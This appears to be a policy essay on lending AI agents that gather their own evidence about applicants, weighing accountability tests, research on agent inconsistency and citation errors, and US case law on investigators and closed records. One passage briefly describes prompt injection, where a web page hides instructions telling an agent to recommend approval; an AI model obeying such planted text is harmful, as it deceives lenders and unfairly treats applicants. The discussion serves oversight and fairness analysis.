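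Restrictions can occasionally improve accuracy. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) studied predictions for bail decisions in New York City. It measured how the inputs differed between groups among people who would have behaved the same way, and adjusted the inputs to remove those differences. The adjusted algorithms no longer discriminated by the paper's measure, and they also predicted more accurately. The method adjusts inputs rather than shortening the list of them, but it shows that excluding forbidden grounds doesn't always reduce accuracy.

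Finally, a regulator can reduce the drawbacks of a fixed list by adding to it. If people learn from a capable model that rent payments or bank account cash flow predict repayment, they can define a specific measure, test it and approve it. Research on lenders that already use cash-flow measures found that these measures generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores. Adding such a measure lets applicants benefit from the discovery and still check and dispute the input. This approach works only for findings that people can turn into a definable fact, and only as fast as someone approves them.

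## What is lost when an agent chooses its own evidence

An AI agent can use a fact about an applicant that nobody has defined or approved as an input. This avoids the main drawback of a fixed list, which leaves out evidence a capable model could use. But validators, courts and applicants relied on that list. According to the fourth premise of the case for specified inputs, decisions made without the list fail at least one of the five tests.

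### One application, step by step

The lender gives the agent our applicant's form, her credit file and a web search tool, and asks it to assess whether she can repay an $18,000 car loan. The agent writes a plan to confirm her job and income, check her debts, and look for signs of financial trouble. It reads the credit file, which still contains the stranger's missed payment. Then it searches for her name and town and opens four of the results. One is a local news story that the bakery where she works may close. Another is a court listing of an eviction case against a woman with her name.

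The agent now has to choose which of these to follow up. It searches for the eviction, which was actually another woman's, and finds a landlord's complaint on a review website that seems to fit. It doesn't search for more news about the bakery, so it misses a story from a month later about a buyer who kept all the staff. After 12 web pages it stops and recommends refusal, citing unstable housing and doubtful employment.

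The designer of a scorecard faces most of the same choices, but makes them once for all applicants, before seeing any of them.

| What the agent chose during the run | What the scorecard's designer settled in advance |
|---|---|
| To look into her job, her debts and signs of trouble | Which factors the scorecard scores |
| To search the web for her name and town | Which credit bureau supplies the records |
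| To treat the court listing as hers | Which bureau to trust to match records to people |
| To follow up the eviction and not the bakery | Nothing, because every applicant has the same inputs |
| To stop after 12 pages | How many inputs to use and how many years to look back |
| To count a possible closure against her | How many points each answer earns |

The designer of a scorecard may also choose inputs badly, but a validator can find a bad choice before it affects anyone, and a single correction applies to every later applicant.

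### How close lenders are to this

Some lenders already use agents for parts of this work. TD, a bank in Canada and the United States, has an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, as Crosman (2026) reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*. A mortgage lender generally knows in advance which documents it needs, so an agent that collects them has much less freedom than the one in the example.

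Customers Bank in Pennsylvania is at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) describes a pilot for business loans, which the bank typically took 30 to 60 days to close. It also reports that the parent company is scaling the process. Faster closing does not show that the system chooses its own evidence.

Much of the other material on lending agents is marketing. For instance, American Banker's *A banking leader's playbook for AI agents in servicing and lending* (2026) is sponsored by Druid AI, a vendor. In hiring, job applicants have sued the software company Eightfold over how it compiles information about candidates, but their allegations don't establish how the product works.

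An agent that searches freely and then recommends refusing a consumer would therefore go further than what TD has deployed. Building one wouldn't be technically difficult, because general research agents already search the web, read what they find and write reports with citations. Most of the measurements below come from such agents or from simulated financial tasks, so they are indirect evidence about lending.

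### Evidence that nobody could have listed

An agent's evidence set is everything it retrieved or was given about one case before the decision. For our applicant, the set was the form, the credit file and 12 web pages, and nobody could have written that list the day before.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that banks' model inventories fit agents badly because they record a model's inputs, outputs and validation status as fixed attributes. An agent's inputs include search results, retrieved documents and the work of other agents, all of which depend on what happens during a run. Its validation can also go out of date without any change at the bank if the supplier updates the underlying language model.

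They propose an inventory that software updates continuously, and which stops an agent from running unless it has passed its tests. But even this inventory registers the agent's tools, its instructions and its underlying model before the agent runs. So their argument supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. A bank can list in advance where an agent is able to look, but not what it will find there. (American bank regulators ask for neither at present, since SR 26-2 excludes agents.)

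The agent also gathers different evidence for different applicants. Suppose a man with the same income and debts applies on the same day, and the agent reads two pages about him, neither of which mentions housing. The lender approves him. An auditor checking whether the agent treated the two applicants alike can't compare their eviction records, because the agent never looked for an eviction in his case. The audit in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) was much easier. It covered an online lending platform whose approvals and prices were fully automated, and the researchers could see every risk variable the lender had used for each applicant.

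A scorecard also makes gaps visible. If the credit bureau has no figure for someone's oldest account, the column is blank, and the designer has already decided how to score a blank. When an agent's report doesn't mention something, the agent may never have searched for it, may have searched and found nothing, or may have found it and left it out. Our applicant lost her loan partly because the agent never searched for the bakery's sale. To discover this, the lender would need a record of the agent's searches, not just a list of the pages it read, and someone would have to notice which search was missing.

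### The same applicant twice

If the lender ran the agent again on the same application, it could easily get a different set of evidence. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same question about cybersecurity ten times. Each report cited about 80 web pages, and a typical pair of reports had only one or two of those pages in common. The reports agreed more on substance, but only about one in eight of the organisations, products and other named things that appeared in either of two reports appeared in both.

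The evidence an agent chooses for a loan application should vary less than this. Pykälä and Kaski's question was broad, with an enormous number of relevant pages, and agreement was highest for categories with few members, such as well-known hacking groups. If only a dozen pages are about an applicant, an agent has less to choose from. Even when an agent chooses different pages, they can support the same fact. Pykälä and Kaski also tested only one system on one question.

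Some of the variation comes from search engines. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, found that repeating a query after a short interval returned noticeably different results, and that the results differed more after a week. The model also adds variation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) isolated the model's part by giving agents simulated tools that always returned the same answer to the same request. Over 1,140 runs, the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they entered, such as the wording of a search, were less stable, at 0.69. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

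In those tests the varying details did little harm, because typing "Alice" or "alice" into a contact list finds the same person. Wording matters more in a web search. Searching for our applicant's name with "eviction" will return different pages than searching for it with "employer", and what the agent reads first influences what it looks for next.

Final decisions also vary, though less than the steps that lead to them. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) had agents decide several times whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate each invented alert about suspicious transactions. The agents reached the same decision in every run in 68% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In a second task involving faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%.

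Those models are no longer current, but newer ones vary too. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents simulated data on investment returns and had them judge whether the returns were predictable. With three commercial models, two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% to 20% of the time. The agents weren't searching for anything, so even if a lender fixed the evidence set, the agent might not make the same recommendation twice. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), a test of circuit design, two runs of the same task differed by an average of 15 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. Circuit design is very different from lending, but the result suggests that the latest models still have this problem.

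An average rate of disagreement between runs doesn't show who is affected. Suppose a lending agent's recommendation differs between two runs 15% of the time. This could mean that every applicant has about an 8% chance of an unusual result, or that 70% of applicants always get the same answer while the other 30% are equally likely to get either one. The second is probably closer to the truth, since very strong and very weak applications should be the easiest to judge consistently. If so, chance has the most influence on borderline applications, where the agent's judgement matters most.

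Better models may not fix this quickly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They measured the consistency of outcomes by averaging

$$(2p-1)^2$$

over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets only 0.36. This is a strict measure, but the trend is still informative. The models became much more accurate, while their outcomes remained inconsistent. Overall reliability, which also includes how well an agent copes with rephrased instructions and predicts its own failures, improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on tasks that involve web research.

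Consistency alone isn't enough, however. Across the 8,000 runs in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but not on hard tasks, where 52 of the 61 consistent combinations of task and model gave a wrong answer. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) tested groups of up to 50 agents on real credit applications. Some groups made the same decisions from run to run largely because they gave almost every application the same verdict. The agents used small open models, so a bank's system would probably do better, but a regulator who asked only for repeatable decisions could get them from a system that rejects nearly every applicant.

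### Pages about the wrong person

Credit files contain mistakes, such as the stranger's missed payment, but anyone can publish a web page. A former partner could post a false complaint about our applicant, and someone with a bad record could pay for flattering articles. A page can also contain hidden instructions for any agent reading it to recommend approval, which is known as prompt injection.

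Pages written in good faith can also mislead an agent. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how search agents fail, describes an agent that had to identify a person from three biographical clues. It followed a snippet from a crossword-solving site to a man with a different surname and gave his name as the answer. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) identifies several types of situations that lead to such mistakes, including people who share a name, records from the wrong date, near-duplicate documents, and the same name in two different systems. All of these could occur in a loan application. For example, a court may hold both an eviction claim and the later order dismissing it, under almost the same title.

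Even a small error rate adds up. Suppose that each page an agent retrieves has a 3% chance of being a wrong adverse match, meaning that it contains something damaging about another person that the agent attributes to the applicant. The figure is invented, since the true rate would depend on the agent and on the name. If the pages are independent, the chance of at least one wrong adverse match among $n$ pages is

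$$1-(1-0.03)^n$$

This is 31% for our applicant, with 12 pages, and 6% for the man with two. Neither number depends on how well they repay their debts.

Independence means that a mistake on one page doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. This is unrealistic because websites copy from each other and the same model reads every page. In the extreme case where all 12 pages repeat a single court listing, the chance of any wrong match falls back to 3%, but when the match is wrong, all 12 pages seem to confirm it. With or without independence, she can expect an average of 0.36 wrong matches, six times his 0.06.

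A second agent may be a less effective check than a lender hopes, for a similar reason. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written in a personal capacity by two Federal Reserve employees, analyses large groups of agents built on one foundation model (a general-purpose model that many products share). It shows mathematically that adding agents doesn't dilute a fault in the shared model. The paper uses illustrative numbers and concerns the whole financial system, but the same logic applies to one agent that reviews another's reading of a court listing.

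The 3% rate would also vary from person to person. Someone with a very common name might face 10% per page, which gives a 72% chance over 12 pages, while someone with a rare name might face 0.5%, which gives 6%. An agent may also recognise some wrong matches and ignore them. If it caught four out of five, our applicant's risk would fall to 7% and the other applicant's to about 1%, so the gap between them would shrink in percentage points but the ratio would stay about the same. More pages can also mean more good news, or a detail that exposes the mistake.

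Because the agent decides how many pages to read, it can spread this risk unfairly. If it reads 12 pages about people with one kind of name and two about everyone else, the first group will suffer six times as many wrong matches, even if the agent is equally careful with every page. A lender could look for such differences by auditing the agent's steps as well as its decisions. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) tried this kind of audit on 24,000 simulated credit applications, varying cues such as the applicant's gender, university and employer. It found counterparts of three patterns of agent behaviour from its earlier hiring tests.

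### What the agent can find

The same freedom could have got our applicant her loan. An agent reading her credit file might notice that the missed payment belongs to an account opened in a city where she has never lived, and ask an employee to check. The scorecard would just subtract the points. An agent could also find that she has paid off a debt her file still shows as open, or that the bakery has a new owner.

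Insurance has a similar problem with missing facts. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) starts from a language model that receives only the application and a fixed guidebook. That design is simple and fast, but it has no structured way to resolve a missing or ambiguous fact. It may also miss a rule violation when the decisive fact has to be worked out. For example, if an insurer won't cover buildings close to a river and the application gives only an address, something has to look up the distance.

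Agents often fail to notice that information they stored earlier is no longer valid. *STALE* (2026) tests for this, and every model it examined scored well below 60%. An agent that saved the story about the bakery's possible closure could keep using it for the next employee who applied. In the example, the agent had the tools to either correct its picture of the applicant or make it worse, and the outcome depended on a single choice of what to search for next.

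### The five tests without a list

The fourth premise requires only one test to fail, and *review before use* fails. A validator can test the agent on past applications and inspect its tools and instructions, but nobody can review the evidence about our applicant before the agent finds it. This loss is unavoidable in principle, because even a perfect record of the evidence would be created too late for that review.

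It also conflicts with Kroll and colleagues' requirement that a decision-maker fully specify its rule before knowing whom the rule will affect. The agent chose to pursue evictions and drop the bakery after it had started reading about her. This matters even if the agent wasn't biased against her, because an outsider can't tell whether the evidence justified the choice or the choice merely suited the result. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that a validation exercise certifies only the paths an agent took during testing, and the agent may take others later. How much is lost depends on how much the agent is free to choose. If it only fetches a missing payslip, a reviewer is nearly as well placed as before.

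Much of the damage to *true reasons* comes from poor records. In one ordinary case, Khatchadourian's software filled in a default decision when it couldn't find a valid one in an agent's answer, and the stored records didn't distinguish the defaults from real answers. Better logging would keep a lender with similar software from sending out a refusal that no model had recommended, with a plausible reason attached.

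Better logging wouldn't ensure that the agent describes its sources correctly. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the links almost always worked and usually led to a relevant page, but the page supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Allowing longer searches, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, lowered the share of supported facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

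Other tests have produced better figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. Newer models may also do better. But even at 94% accuracy, if errors were independent, a refusal that cited ten facts would contain at least one unsupported fact almost half the time.

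The mistakes often arise late in the process. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through research systems in which several agents do the reading and a main agent writes the report. In one system, AI-Q, the main agent introduced about 85% of the errors. In a loan case, one agent might correctly note that the woman in the court listing has a different middle initial from the applicant, but the main agent might leave this out of its summary. A lender that kept the intermediate notes could find such a mistake, so the problem is also partly one of record-keeping.

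When an agent chooses its own evidence, the lender loses a common scale for comparing applicants, and no record can restore it. Both of the CFPB's methods for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal need that scale. The lender can still look for the agent's reasons in other ways, such as a replay test, which reruns the decision with one piece of evidence removed. But if the agent would have recommended approval in half of its runs, part of the true reason for the refusal is that it happened to search for the eviction first, which would be an odd reason to give an applicant in a notice.

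*Correction of errors* depends on records more than any other test does. If the lender keeps the court listing and shows it to our applicant, she can prove that she was never the tenant. If she sees only the phrase "unstable housing", she has little to dispute. Even with good records, she loses the chance to check the evidence before she applies for a loan, as she could by ordering her credit file, because the agent hasn't gathered it yet.

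An agent's mistakes may also be harder to correct. If she gets a mistake removed from her credit bureau's file, every lender that uses the bureau should receive the corrected version. If a lender's agent made the mistake from a court listing, the next lender's agent may find the same listing and repeat it. And if the first lender responds to her complaint by running the agent again, the agent may drop the eviction but raise a new objection. The lender could avoid this by reconsidering her on the original evidence with the error removed.

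The lender can no longer demonstrate *exclusion of forbidden grounds* by showing that its system never received a fact, and an agent can also infer facts it hasn't found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a loan-servicing agent with no field for gender. The agent writes reminders to borrowers and proposes freezing accounts or sending them to collection. While choosing the tone of a reminder, it infers from the borrower's name that she is probably a woman, and the inference then affects what it proposes.

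An audit of an artificial log of 6,000 accounts demonstrates how to detect bias in an agent's decisions. Because groups of account holders might differ in risk, the audit divides the accounts into ten bands by risk score and compares people within each band. At equal risk, the agent proposed harsh action 6 percentage points more often for accounts it had labelled as women's. The bias was planted for the test, so the result shows that an auditor could catch such an agent but provides no evidence of how often real agents behave this way.

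The gender inferred in the log was right 85% of the time. The other 902 accounts had the wrong label, and 314 of them received a harsh proposal. About a third of all accounts received one, so most of the 314 would probably have received one with the right label too. But some of the men were worse off because the agent took them for women, and an audit that used only the borrowers' true gender would not show why.

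The loss is partly one of principle, but it is smaller than it looks because a capable model with a long list of permitted inputs can already infer many forbidden traits. An agent may even be easier to audit in one respect, since the lender can search any notes it writes for phrases such as "probably a woman", while a statistical model leaves no such notes. Darapaneni and colleagues accept that this search catches only inferences the agent states, and that a model may act on a trait it never names.

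Using an agent weakens the requirement of *a responsible person* the least. The lender refused the loan and is responsible for that decision, whatever software it used. Darapaneni and colleagues divide such a decision into a prediction, a recommendation, the decision itself and its execution, and someone is normally responsible for each. They argue that if an agent carries out the last three, the company that delegated the work is responsible for all of them. They present this as their own view, not settled law, but any other rule would let a lender escape responsibility by automating more.

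When an agent chooses its own evidence, it is harder for the lender to establish who did what. With the scorecard, the lender could identify the developer who chose the inputs and the validator who checked them. But nobody at the lender chose the court listing, and the people who wrote the agent's instructions may never have thought about evictions. The language model's supplier and the search engine also influenced which pages the agent read. The lender can still make one employee answer for whatever the agent retrieves, as it could if a staff member had researched the applicant.

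## How the law treats human investigators who choose their own evidence

Insurers, employers and lenders paid people to investigate applicants long before software could do it. The investigator decided whom to visit, what to ask and when to stop, and nobody could have listed the answers beforehand. American law mostly let investigators choose their evidence and regulated what they and their clients did with it, so accountability for the resulting decisions did not depend on people fixing the inputs in advance.

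### Reports based on interviews

When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act, he described a company with files on 45 million people, covering their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery. Much of this information came from conversations with neighbours. The Senate report on the bill objected that someone who doesn't know about such a file can't "tell his side of the story". Both passages appear in Outten & Golden's *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a complaint that two job applicants brought in 2026 against a hiring software company.

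The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 defines an investigative consumer report as a report on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of living, based on personal interviews with people who know them.

*Millstone v. O'Hanlon Reports* (1976), a federal appeals court case, shows how badly an investigation could go. James Millstone, a newspaper editor who had just moved from Washington to St. Louis, took out car insurance, and the insurer ordered a report on him. The investigator spent at most half an hour on it. He reported that neighbours thought him a hippie and suspected him of using drugs, and repeated a rumour that Millstone had been evicted from three earlier homes. Most of this came from one neighbour. The reporting company then delayed telling Millstone what was in his file. The courts awarded him $2,500 for the harm and $25,000 in punitive damages.

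The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports*:

- Whoever orders a report must tell the person in writing, within three days, that it may cover their character and way of living, and that they can ask for more information.
- If they ask, the client must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, generally within five days.
- The reporting company may not include a damaging statement from an acquaintance unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm it with a source that has independent and direct knowledge, or the acquaintance is the best possible source.
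- With some exceptions, it may not include an arrest, lawsuit or court judgment unless it has verified the record within the previous 30 days.
- When the report is for a job, it may not ask anything that equal opportunity law would forbid the employer to ask.

Congress added the last three rules in 1996. Before then, an investigator could lawfully pass on a story heard from only one neighbour if the company's procedures were reasonable.

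Federal Trade Commission staff have read "nature and scope" to include the types of questions asked and the types of people interviewed, but not their names or the report itself. To find out what the neighbours said, the person has to ask the reporting company for their file. The company can withhold the names of people it interviewed only for that report, though a person who sues can get them through the court. If the person disputes an item, the company must reinvestigate, usually within 30 days, and delete whatever it can't verify. The company also can't reuse a damaging interview statement after three months without checking it again. A similar rule would stop a lender's AI agent from repeating an old story about a bakery closing without rechecking it.

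The confirmation rule is probably the most useful of these for an agent. With the invented 3% chance of a wrong adverse match on each page, our applicant's risk over 12 pages was 31%. If the lender counts a damaging page only when a second source confirms it, and that source has an independent 3% chance of being wrong about her, her risk falls to about 1%. But both sources may be wrong for the same reason. If two women share a name, for example, a landlord could truthfully confirm that the eviction happened without anyone asking him which woman it was. If the second source repeats the mistake half of the time, her risk falls only to 17%.

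None of these rules protects our applicant. The agent read web pages and didn't interview anybody, so its report isn't an investigative one. The Act's wider duties fall mainly on companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information to supply reports to others, and this lender did its own research. This gap mattered less when a lender had to pay an employee to look into each applicant. An agent can do it for every applicant at very little cost.

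### Deciding on a closed record

American government agencies must follow stricter rules when they decide an individual case, because the Constitution guarantees due process. Those rules don't bind a private lender, but they come from long experience with officials who gather their own evidence, and a legislature could borrow from them.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1937), a state commission had spent years working out how much a telephone company could charge. The commission valued the company's property as of June 1925, and nobody disputed that it could hold hearings on that figure. It then valued the property for each year up to 1933 by adjusting the 1925 figure for price changes. According to Justice Cardozo's opinion, the commission took the adjustments from local tax values, price indices in an engineering magazine,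 and another court's findings in an Illinois case. By this method, the property was worth 76.8% as much in 1932 as in 1925.

The commission allowed a 7% return for the late 1920s, so each million dollars off the valuation reduced the company's permitted profit by $70,000 a year. The commission concluded that the company had earned about $13.3 million too much and ordered it to refund its customers. The company first learned about the price adjustments from the final report in 1934. It asked for a chance to explain or rebut them, and the commission refused.

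The Supreme Court held that this denied the company due process. The company had no way to test the commission's figures, though they may well have been right, since prices did fall in the Depression. Cardozo compared the commission to a judge who announces that he has looked up statistics in a library and found them persuasive. The Court accepted that a commission may take notice of the Depression itself, which everybody knew about, but not of the exact rate at which one company's buildings had lost value.

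*Morgan v. United States* concerned the Secretary of Agriculture's limits on what firms could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and analyse it first. When the case returned in 1938, the Court struck down the Secretary's order because officials who had argued the government's side had also given him proposed findings, which the firms never saw and couldn't answer. A loan officer who relies on an agent's summary is in a similar position. The officer may use the summary, but if it contains an argument against the applicant, the applicant needs to see that argument as well as the evidence.

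*SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) added the rule that an agency's decision stands or falls on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. It said that established court rules on fiduciary duty required this. The Supreme Court found that they didn't, and it declined to consider whether the Commission could have justified its decision in some other way. The protection is limited, because an agency can reach the same result again with better reasons. The Commission did so, and won when the case came back in 1947.

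Together, these cases give a closed record, which is a set of evidence that the decision-maker gathers, then fixes and discloses. The decision may not rely on anything outside it. The affected person can respond to the evidence before the decision. The stated reasons must come from the record, and later reviewers judge the decision by those reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires much of this in formal federal hearings. If an agency relies on a fact outside the record because it is supposedly well known, a party can ask for a chance to disprove it.

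With a closed record, the lender would let its agent search as before. When the agent stopped, the lender would close the record, which would contain the application form, the credit file and the 12 web pages, and send it to the applicant with the draft reasons. She might reply that the evicted woman has a different middle initial and that the missed payment isn't hers, and enclose the story about the bakery's new owner. The lender would then decide using only the record and her reply. If it wanted to check her reply with another search, it would have to show her whatever it found. If she later complained about a refusal based on the eviction, the lender couldn't defend the refusal by citing her debts instead.

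### How it compares with a permitted list

| Test | Permitted list | Closed record |
|---|---|---|
| True reasons | Reasons come from a few inputs, with a common scale for comparing applicants | Reasons must cite evidence in the record, but there is no common scale |
| Correction of errors | The applicant can check some inputs before applying | The applicant can answer each item, and add missing facts, before the decision |
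| Exclusion of forbidden grounds | The system never receives a forbidden fact, though it may infer one | Forbidden facts may get in, but a reviewer can see them |
| Review before use | A validator checks the inputs once for everyone | The applicant checks the evidence in her own case |
| A responsible person | Whoever approved the inputs | Whoever certifies the record and signs the decision |

The closed record is clearly better at correcting errors. A scorecard has no place to record that the bakery has a new owner, so under a permitted list our applicant couldn't use that fact even if she knew it would help. But the advantage depends on her answering. Someone who is ill, reads English badly or is applying to four lenders at once may not get through 12 web pages in time, and the lender will then decide on uncorrected evidence.

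A permitted list is better at excluding forbidden grounds, at least when the list is short. The agent's record might include a church newsletter that mentions our applicant. She can object to it, but the lender has already read it, and nobody can be sure it will have no effect. Courts have the same problem when a judge tells a jury to disregard something it has heard.

Neither arrangement proves that the stated reasons were the real ones. A closed record limits what a lender may cite, but the lender's model could rely on one item and cite another. A large language model also brings general knowledge from its training, and nobody can put all of that into a record. The distinction in *Ohio Bell* helps a little. A model may rely on the general fact that small bakeries often close, as the commission could rely on the fact of the Depression. But if it counts a particular neighbourhood's eviction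 rate against the applicant, that figure belongs in the record. This rule is hard to enforce because an outsider can't see which facts the model drew on. Nobody can fully enforce it against human officials either, because they also learn facts from outside the record.

These institutions cast doubt on the first premise of the case for specified inputs, that nobody is accountable for a decision unless it passes all five tests. Nobody can review a witness's testimony before the witness gives it, so a tribunal fails the test of review before use, just as an agent that searches freely does. Yet few people would conclude that a well-run tribunal is unaccountable. It makes more sense to relax the test, so that evidence about a particular person may pass if she can examine it after it is gathered but before it is used against her.

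The validator would still be necessary with that relaxation. Our applicant can discover that one eviction isn't hers, but not that the agent reads 12 pages about people with her kind of name and two about everyone else. Tribunals also usually apply a legal standard that existed before the case began. A lender with a closed record but no fixed standard could read about her and then decide that a possible bakery closure justifies refusing a loan.

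### The right to contest an automated decision

Legal scholars were adapting due process to software well before AI agents existed. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined the systems that American governments used for decisions such as who was eligible for welfare benefits. In Colorado, programmers had written at least 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. People lost benefits under rules that no legislature had passed, and they couldn't learn this from the notices, which the same software generated. Citron proposed that these systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on a computer's output, because people tend to trust it too much.

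A record of the evidence alone wouldn't have been enough in Colorado, because the facts about a claimant could all be correct while the rule was wrong. Likewise, an agent could record only true facts about our applicant and still refuse her because it treats any gap between jobs as a sign of dishonesty. She would need its reasons as well as the record to see that.

Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue that the United States should give people a right to challenge individual AI decisions, in addition to rules for testing whole systems. The EU's GDPR already includes a right to contest certain automated decisions, but it leaves most of the procedure to the company. The paper compares several existing ways of contesting a decision, which differ in whether the law fixes a detailed procedure or sets a general standard, and in whether it also gives people substantive rights.

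Disputes over credit card bills show how much the details matter. A US cardholder generally has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute and can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Card companies resolve very large numbers of disputes under these rules without a hearing, and the cardholder doesn't need a lawyer. The rules work partly because the question is narrow, such as whether a shop delivered the goods. Whether someone is likely to repay a loan is much harder to settle by letter.

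For the same reason, a right to answer a closed record would need rules about proof. Our applicant may be unable to prove that she was never evicted, because documents showing this rarely exist. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sensibly requires the company to delete disputed items it can't verify. If the same rule applied to lenders, the lender would have to show that the court listing refers to her, instead of leaving her to prove that it refers to somebody else.

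### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

A current lawsuit may determine whether some of the old rules for investigators apply to AI. Eightfold sells software that rates how well each applicant matches a job, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and ranks the applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company in a California state court on January 20, 2026. They argue that the software compiles consumer reports, so applicants should have the rights that come with such reports. They don't allege discrimination.

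According to the complaint, Eightfold combines what applicants submit with the employer's own records and with information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It allegedly also infers things such as people's personalities and how likely they are to join a company like the one hiring. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview for either. She says nobody told her about a report, showed her a copy or let her dispute it.

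Fortune (2026) reported that Eightfold disputes these allegations. Some of the most striking, including the claim that Eightfold used Kistler's location and online tracking data, rest on "information and belief", which means her lawyers believe them but don't claim to know them first-hand. An applicant who has never seen her file can hardly be more specific. This shows why a right to see the file has to come before a right to dispute it, though it doesn't make the allegations more likely to be true.

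On April 20, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argued that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use. In July it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

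Part of this is a factual dispute about whether the software uses outside data. At this stage a court generally assumes that the facts in a complaint are true, so the decision will probably depend on the legal question of whether a company supplies reports to others when an employer runs its software. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* mentions the possible defences that Eightfold doesn't assemble information in order to supply reports and that the Act exempts information about a company's own dealings with the person. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' case gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to making its own inferences about a candidate. That seems right as a matter of policy, since an applicant knows what her CV says but can't guess what a model has inferred from it.

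In Circular 2024-06, of October 2024, the CFPB explained that the Act often governs reports and scores that employers get from third parties for hiring decisions, as Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) reported. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025, which FindLaw describes as leaving job seekers' protections in a legal grey area. The complaint still quotes the circular's statements that the developer of a scoring tool could be covered if it uses data from public sources or other employers, and that a company could be covered if it collects data on consumers to train a scoring algorithm. The circular never bound the courts, so the plaintiffs can make the same argument without it, but they can no longer say that the CFPB agrees with them.

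The case was in state court in February, as National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) reported. Eightfold moved it to the federal court for the Northern District of California on March 2, according to AI CERTs, and Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives the federal case number as 3:26-cv-1768. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the consumer reporting theory as undecided on October 1. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion to dismiss by early December.

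The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants with one violation each could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts shouldn't stretch decades-old laws to cover developers and should leave the matter to legislators.

If the plaintiffs win, they would gain a protection that our car-loan applicant doesn't have. An employer must give an applicant a copy of a consumer report, and enough time to respond, before rejecting her because of it, while a lender only has to send its notice after refusing. The employment rule comes fairly close to a closed record, although the employer can still rely on something outside the report. Even a complete victory might not help people whose employer builds its own agent to search the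 web, because that employer wouldn't be supplying reports to anyone else.

European law avoids this gap. Article 14 of the GDPR applies whenever an organisation obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, whoever did the searching. Within a month at the latest, the organisation must tell the person what categories of data it has, why it is using them and where they came from, including whether the source was public. It only has to name the categories, so "court records" could be enough, and the person has to make a separate request under Article 15 to get a copy. A lender could also refuse a loan before the month is up. So Article 14 gives people notice of an investigation but doesn't close the record.

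### Cost, secrecy, delay and questioning

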